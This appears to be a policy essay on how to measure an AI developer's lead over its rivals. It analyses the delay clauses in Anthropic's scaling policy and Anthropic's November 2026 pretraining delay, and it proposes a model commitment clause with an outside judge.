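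Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two reasons why outsiders struggle to fill this gap. The most important AI research happens inside companies that outsiders can't see into, and realistic tests need a lot of expensive computing power.

Published cyber scores are less useful for comparing developers than they appear. Anthropic reports 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench and 61 percent for GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each lab's score comes from different tasks. The 15-point gap could mean that OpenAI's tasks were harder. AISI's hardest cyber range doesn't allow a comparison either, because the only published scores on it are for OpenAI's models.

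The most recent good comparisons are from the spring. jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises AI research, reports Epoch AI's estimates of how far models were ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90 percent range 3 to 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (range 1 to 5). This suggests Anthropic led at building exploits in April, but both companies have since released much stronger models.

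In biology, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent on designing proteins that bind to a target, but there is no comparable score for OpenAI. OpenAI's progress in biology is also unclear, because its own tests found little change since GPT-6 Astra while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to thezvi. The two developers have no shared results on persuasion or safety research. For autonomy, the only tests are the computer-use and freelance ones, which lack scores for GPT-6.2 Astra.

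AISI may be able to fill some of these gaps. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists it among the evaluators that tested Fable 5.2 before release. If AISI gave both models the same tasks, it could publish a comparison without new access to either model.

### When the nearest rival differs by domain

In Anthropic's November results, OpenAI was the closest rival to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in coding and scientific research, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was closest in computer use, knowledge work and chart reading. Fable led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every test but trailed Carbon in business workflows, 51.4 to 53.9 percent.

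Countries can also lead in some areas and trail in others. Polyakova, writing for the think tank CEPA, finds the United States ahead in capability and capital, and China ahead in cost and industrial capacity. A government that looks only at whose models are best may misjudge how quickly another country can build and run more of them.

Suppose developer A is five months ahead of developer B in automated AI research and eight months ahead in cyber capabilities. Developer C is nine months behind A in AI research but only three months behind in cyber capabilities. If A's board looks only at B, a four-month delay appears safe in both domains. But C will reach A's present cyber capabilities a month before the delay ends.

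Whether the delay is safe depends on its purpose. If A wants time to learn how to control its research systems, it can take the four months and still be a month ahead of B. If A wants time for hospitals and banks to fix their software, it has only three months before C's model could put them at risk.

A simple approach is to compare the developer with an imaginary rival that has the best score of any competitor in each domain. This works for misuse, since the harm can come from whichever developer reaches a dangerous capability first. But it overstates the risk that a competitor will overtake the developer, because one competitor's hacking skill doesn't speed up another's research.

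Three findings would change the answer. If C has a stronger unreleased model, A has less than three months. If C's safeguards are as good as A's, C catching up is much less dangerous, and four months may be fine. If the public can already use B's model to find flaws and C's to exploit them, the danger could arrive before either company reaches A's level on its own.

### When a specialist matches the leader in one dangerous domain

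Suppose D's model is 20 points below A's on the ECI, a gap of about 17 months at the recent pace of progress, but equally good at hacking. This is plausible, since specialised models can have low general scores. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may put their limited resources into a few central areas, such as coding, and neglect the rest.

A could delay for four months without being overtaken in general capability, but the delay wouldn't keep the hacking ability out of the world, because D already has it. If A also kept its model from defenders, it could make things worse. A should give defenders access immediately and use the delay to work on dangers that D doesn't yet pose, such as losing control of much more capable systems.

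A should first check that D really has caught up in cyber, using unpublished tasks that D couldn't have trained for. The tests should include complete attacks, because D's model might be good at building exploits but poor at finding flaws. If D's model fails on the unpublished tasks or the complete attacks, A may still have a cyber lead to use.

The judgment also depends on who can use D's model and what D specialises in. A company that lets only a few vetted customers use its model poses less danger than one that offers it as a free download. A model trained only on genetic sequences won't help D build better language models, but if D specialises in coding, it can use its model for AI research and might then catch up everywhere else in much less than 17 months.

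### When a developer leads in AI research but trails overall

Now suppose A is seven points behind B on the ECI but gains 28 points a year, while B gains 14, because A's AI systems do more of its research. At those rates, A will draw level in six months. On a general score, only B appears to have a lead it could use for safety work, but if B pauses development for four months, A will overtake it after three.

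A delay would set A back too. If A stops capability work for four months, B gains another 4.7 points, and A then needs ten months to draw level. A catches up in month 14 instead of month 6, so each month of delay pushes the date back by two months.

A may still have good reason to wait. It is the first to have research systems this capable, so it will be the first to face the danger that they advance faster than people can control them. If B is five months behind in automated research, A can spend four months on the problem and keep a month of its lead. The delay would be safe in that domain, but it wouldn't protect anyone from dangerous abilities that B already has through its overall lead.

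The answer depends most on why A is growing faster, which can be hard to establish, as it has been with Anthropic recently. thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the ECI, and suggests that it may have grown faster partly because it was catching up in capabilities and resources. Globaia reports that if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, METR would consider its lower estimate of 1.4 times, which includes other companies' models, closer to the truth.

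A company that is catching up can adopt methods its rivals have already tried, so its progress will probably slow once it draws level, whereas a company that has automated its research will probably keep up its pace and pull ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are now roughly level, so their next few releases should help show whether either has automated its research.

It also matters whether the speed-up is a single jump or keeps growing. Globaia describes forecasts by the AI Futures Project based on METR's findings. In these forecasts, 2027 brings about two years' worth of progress if the present pace holds, and four to five years' worth if each gain speeds up the next. At a steady 4.5 times B's pace, A would close its seven-point gap in under two months. B's board would have very little time for a delay, even though B still had the higher score.

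### Choosing the weights after seeing the results

One objection to any rule that uses weights is that a developer can choose them to get the verdict it wants, without misreporting any scores. In the September results for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, OpenAI leads if all tests are weighted equally, which gives the three tests that Anthropic won 30 percent of the total. Anthropic would lead if those three together counted for more than 60 percent. It could defend that choice by arguing that customers care most about computer use, knowledge work and expert questions, but OpenAI could make an equally good case for coding and science.

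Leaving out a test has the same effect as giving it zero weight. Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI used to show that its new model beat Fable 5.2, isn't among the benchmarks on Anthropic's page.

A developer wants to appear ahead of its competitors when it is selling a model, but if it has promised to delay only while it leads, it may prefer to appear level with them. It could use the same results to support both claims.

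More flexible indexes could make this judgment easier. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions Epoch AI's plans to let users choose benchmarks so that the score gives more weight to skills such as coding. This would help someone who has already decided that coding matters most, but a company could also use it to produce a flattering ranking.

A developer can fix the weights before the results come in, or let outsiders set them, but someone still has to judge how much danger the subject of each test poses. The ECI already removes some of the developer's discretion by estimating difficulty from the data, and Epoch AI limits cherry-picking by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

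Fixing the weights early only partly prevents companies from choosing weights that favour them, because they know their own strengths. The pattern that distinguishes Claude from other models lasted through nearly a year of releases, so Anthropic could have guessed in January which weights would suit it in June. Outside judges have less to gain, though they may have favourites too. It would be safer to ask several of them to choose weights separately, and then report how many of their choices put each developer ahead.

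This approach would probably have favoured OpenAI on the September results, because the three tests OpenAI lost would need twice the weight they get under equal weighting to change the outcome. It therefore answers the worry about weights well. It answers the worry about which tests a company publishes less well, because no choice of weights can make up for a missing score. If a judge gives hacking 40 percent of the total and the two companies took different hacking tests, the judge has to guess how they compare on that 40 percent.

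## Writing the definition into a commitment

In Appendix A of version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to act on a lead when two conditions hold. Anthropic must have developed a "highly capable" model, or be about to, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

If both are true, Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this, "until and unless we no longer believe ...".

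### What the wording leaves open

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which requires either the ability to replace the company's research staff or a doubled pace of progress. The promise applies only to such models, so Anthropic could be a year ahead in hacking, or on a general index, without having to delay anything under this clause.

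"Significant lead", which decides when the delay ends, has no stated domain, unit or size. Suppose developer A adopts the same wording, is five months ahead of B in automated AI research and is level with B on a general index. A would have to delay if the lead refers to AI research, but its duty would end immediately if the lead refers to general capability. Both conditions most naturally refer to AI research, but a company under commercial pressure could choose the general-capability reading.

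"Soon" has no number attached either, and it can conflict with "significant". If "soon" means within six months and a significant lead is anything over three, a company with a four-month lead doesn't have to start a delay, but one that has already started has to continue. That is workable, just as a thermostat can switch on and off at different temperatures. But if "soon" means within two months and a significant lead is over four, a company with a three-month lead starts its delay and ends it immediately.

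It is also unclear how to apply the threshold to a rival, because Anthropic defines it relative to its own past pace. Suppose developer A speeds up from 14 to 24 points a year on a general index and developer B speeds up from 8 to 16. Only B has doubled its pace, so B might count as having a highly capable model while A does not, even though A is moving faster.

A change Anthropic made in July adds to the difficulty. If AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stays constant, Anthropic doesn't consider the threshold crossed. Suppose B gains 14 points a year with AI, the same as before, but would gain only 7 without it. B's research depends heavily on automation, but B wouldn't pass the speed test.

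The standard of proof matters more than any of these gaps. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors to start a delay, so the promise doesn't apply when it doesn't know how close they are. Ending a delay requires only Anthropic's own belief.

Appendix A has a second promise to delay, for cases where rivals are close but careful. The table shows how the two promises fit together once Anthropic has a highly capable model.

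| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, and to delay until it does |
| A rival is close and has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |
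| Too little to tell | No promise to delay |

The last two rows probably describe most of the situations that Anthropic will face. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. This discretion leaves careful managers free to act, but it gives outsiders no standard for holding management to account if it is careless.

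### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting by August 2026, also has a clause about rivals, but it works in the opposite direction. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that capability area. First it has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

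OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to use a lead for anything. It is better drafted than Anthropic's in one respect. It specifies the domain, so a rival's reckless release in biology wouldn't justify weaker safeguards against hacking. If OpenAI can't tell what its rival has done, it keeps the stricter rule, whereas Anthropic would have no duty to delay in the same position.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has no clause about being ahead. The company recommends some precautions to the whole industry, since they would do little good if only one developer took them, and says its own adoption may depend on what others do.

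Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to OpenAI's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. Both versions started from strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals were lax. Since February 2026, the policy has started from weaker requirements, which Anthropic promises to strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

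A lead now matters more than it did before. It used to be one reason among several for not using an exception, but a clear lead is now one of only two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay.

### November 2026

The promise came closest to being tested in late 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares three versions of the prospectus, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, covers the weeks that followed. In the table below, "pretraining" means the first and largest stage of training a model.

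| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | The prospectus discloses that Anthropic recently chose to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. |
| 2 November | An amended version warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and judges, with some uncertainty, that this model hasn't met the threshold. |
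| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold. |
| 19 November | The shares start trading. |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay to pretraining and other safety measures in an essay. |

The judgements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because the earlier one concerned a single finished model, while Anthropic based its determination on its overall pace and the models it expected to build. But they expose a flaw in Appendix A, which applies "highly capable" only to individual models. A company's overall pace may double without any one model having crossed the threshold. Whether Anthropic would "imminently" have such a model depends on which future models it had in mind and when it expected them, and Zinner found neither detail in the filing.

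The judgement was also close. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of that assessment implied a factor of 1.97. Whether the lead promise applied could therefore depend on a difference of 1.5 percent, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the determination, so a promise that depends on them is hard to enforce. Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts of how future models would score. Forecasts are still the right basis for acting early, because benchmark results lag behind the research. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened.

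The measures of 30 November were real but limited. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft.

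Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

### Did the lead promise apply?

Anthropic doesn't appear to have claimed that it was in the lead under Appendix A, and the coverage of the filings and of Amodei's essay contains no such claim. On 10 November the company said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would report further.

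Anthropic probably chose this delay independently of its lead promise. It had disclosed the delay by 26 October, two weeks before it determined that it had met the threshold. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. His condition for ending it concerned safety and security and did not mention how close rivals were.

Amodei's view of the competition makes it hard to see how the promise could apply. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

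Larger leads do occur. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This delay was longer than the one in November, and it also fell outside the promise because Anthropic hadn't yet determined that it had met the threshold. Neither this "model lead" nor the "commercial lead" in Amodei's November essay refers to automated AI research, the only capability that can trigger Appendix A.

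The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes capability research 20 percent faster. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would get as much done as in 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by about 2.3 days. Even if the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be only a week.

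The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is far too little. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and under the 20 percent assumption Anthropic would lose two weeks of progress in total. He compares this to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour isn't much help.

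The wait could still be useful as a rehearsal. Two weeks gives safety researchers a first look at a model before it helps to build its successor, and it shows whether a company can enforce such a rule internally. But Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work, and a better way to train models can serve both safety and capabilities.

### Unreleased models

Any promise that depends on having a lead needs evidence about rivals, and the most important evidence is usually secret. A rival's best public model shows what the rival could do when it finished training that model, which may have been months ago.

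Suppose B would need six months at its usual pace to get from its best public model to the level of A's best internal one. B released that model two months ago after three months of testing, so it has had five months to improve since it finished training. It may therefore need only one more month to match A, rather than the six estimated from public scores.

Anthropic's record shows how large the error can be. In May, someone judging the company by its generally available models would have missed Mythos, which it had been holding back since February. At the end of October, they would have missed the three newer internal models that provided much of METR's evidence of acceleration. In late November, Anthropic was again postponing the general release of some advanced models and limiting internal use of one, so a rival relying on public scores could have underestimated the company.

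Safety measures make this worse. When A holds back a model for testing, A's lead becomes harder to see. B may think it is ahead and relax, or think it has almost caught up and race.

Under Appendix A, a rival's secrecy also lets a company go faster. If OpenAI reveals nothing about its internal models, Anthropic can't have clear evidence that OpenAI is far behind, so it has no duty to delay. If OpenAI adopted the same wording and Anthropic was just as secretive, OpenAI would have no duty to delay either. Both companies could then proceed at full speed even if one was six months ahead.

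An evaluator working inside both companies could fix this, but only with enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise of employee-like access no longer fully holds, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and awkward. Until evaluators can see inside both companies, a commitment needs a rule for what to assume about a rival that discloses nothing.

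Share offerings are a partial substitute. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches concedes, and Anthropic's filings contained details that companies don't usually volunteer. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes one such detail, that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as they had on average in 2024. Comparable filings from rivals would give a judge figures that lawyers had checked, but they wouldn't reveal what an unreleased model can do.

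### The critics and Karnofsky's defence

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the February rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They doubt that a published report admitting high risk while justifying deployment would provoke the same reaction as an actual pause, which would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

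Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in its defence that the old promise could have done harm. As Williams and Freund summarise the company's reasoning, a developer that paused alone would fall behind less responsible ones and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky thinks regulation strong enough to solve this problem is unlikely, and that the highest security standards aren't yet achievable. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause.

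Williams and Freund largely accept this. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would break, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old policy. But they wanted more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or a board vote before the company deploys a model above a certain level.

The events of November offer some support for Karnofsky's point about incentives. Nine days before its shares started trading, when saying nothing would have been easier, Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious threshold. Under the old rules, it might have argued for longer that it had not yet met it.

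However, the new policy moves the same incentive to the judgment about Anthropic's lead. Declaring that the threshold has been met now has few consequences for the company, but concluding that it has a significant lead could oblige it to stop work. Nobody has shown that Anthropic overrated its rivals to avoid this, and there was good evidence of a close race in November. But a rule shouldn't depend on the company resisting the temptation to do so.

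Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubted in October that Anthropic would slow down alone at all. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he reads the prospectus as saying that pacing, apart from admitting evaluators, has to happen across the industry. He describes the core business plan as getting AI to improve itself, and says Anthropic warns that it would otherwise lose to rivals. He was partly wrong, because with the November measures Anthropic did act alone, though on a small scale.

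His later criticism is about enforcement. He values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, but he doesn't see how to write a requirement for them that a determined company couldn't game.

Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the delay itself. Outsiders never saw the original November date for pretraining, and they won't see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that in June the company proposed to pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. The November delay didn't depend on rivals, which is an improvement, but nobody outside Anthropic can verify it.

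There is a reasonable case for leaving a commitment vague. Anthropic revised its research threshold in both April and July because it kept finding cases that the wording handled badly, and a fixed number of months could go wrong in the same way. Anthropic could address this by writing down a number that it can change only with advance public notice. At present, it can publish a new version of its policy on the day that version takes effect, so it could rewrite its promise about a lead on the day the promise would begin to bind.

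### A model clause

The clause below is a proposal for a company like A. It would apply once A or an outside judge concludes that A has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, or will cross it within three months.

| Element | Proposed wording | Anthropic's Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Automated AI research, for decisions about training and internal use. For a decision to release a model, the capability that makes the release dangerous. | Automated AI research to start a delay, nothing stated to end one |
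| Unit | The months the nearest rival would need to match A's best model if A stood still | None |
| Rivals | Every developer in any country that could catch up within 12 months. For releases, the first one likely to release a similar model with weaker safeguards. | "Competitor", undefined |
| Evidence | The same tests on each developer's best models, released or not. If a rival shares nothing, the judge adds the time since it trained its best public model. | "Clear evidence", undefined |
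| Judge | An outside evaluator that A can't dismiss during a delay, and that publishes its best estimate and a range | Anthropic |
| Duty | If the best estimate is at least three months, A stops training stronger models and using its newest ones for capability research, for half the estimated lead. | Delay as needed |
| Review | Every month. The delay ends early if the judge accepts A's safety argument or puts the remaining lead below one month. | None |
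| Changes | After 90 days' notice, and never during a delay | On publication |

The rule for silent rivals assumes that they have kept improving at their usual pace, so that A doesn't delay because of a lead it doesn't have. A rival could exploit this assumption by hiding its weakness, but it would gain little, since A's delays use only half of the estimated lead.

Using only half the estimated lead also leaves room for error. Suppose the judge estimates three months, with a standard deviation of a month and a half. If A then delays for six weeks, there is about a one-in-six chance that its true lead was shorter than that and the rival overtakes it. If A had to be 95 percent sure of staying ahead, it couldn't begin the same delay until the estimate reached about four months. Leading companies are often only a few months apart, so that standard would rule out most delays.

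An outside judge is necessary because everyone inside the company has a stake. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, approves the choice of external reviewers, but according to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A company's board should still be able to delay for longer than the judge requires.

### Applying it to Anthropic in November

The clause would have taken effect by 10 November if Anthropic expected the models behind its determination within three months. Anthropic would have had to give a date, but the filing didn't include one.

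The judge would then have compared Anthropic with OpenAI, and probably with Google. Late in the month, Epoch AI's general index rated the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as level. No shared results existed for automated AI research, and METR had measured the pace of only one company. If the judge used the general index as a stand-in and guessed that each company's best internal model was one to four months ahead of its public one, Anthropic would be anywhere from three months behind OpenAI to three months ahead, with a best estimate of no gap.

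So the clause would have required no delay, and Anthropic chose to wait six weeks anyway. The clause would have required a company with a three-month lead to wait the same six weeks and to stop the capability work that Anthropic continued.

The verdict could change quickly. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, the two companies would be three months apart by late February, and that month's review would start a delay. If OpenAI had also doubled its pace, there might never be a delay, so a measurement of OpenAI's pace would help the judge most.

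A lead clause can cover only what one company can do alone without being overtaken. One objection is that the clause lets a company cross a threshold for dangerous acceleration and then requires nothing of it. Häggström would presumably see that as a reason to reject lead conditions altogether. But basic precautions should apply whoever is ahead, and Anthropic already plans some for this threshold, including full logs of its AI development and more ambitious security research.

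When the race is close, the rule should bind every developer. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a new frontier model to build the next. If all developers wait equally long, none has to give up its lead over the others. A government could apply the model clause similarly, treating all American developers as one and Chinese developers as the rivals. If the gap is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, half the lead would be 3 to 6 months. The government would first have to check that the gap is as wide in automated AI research as in general capability.
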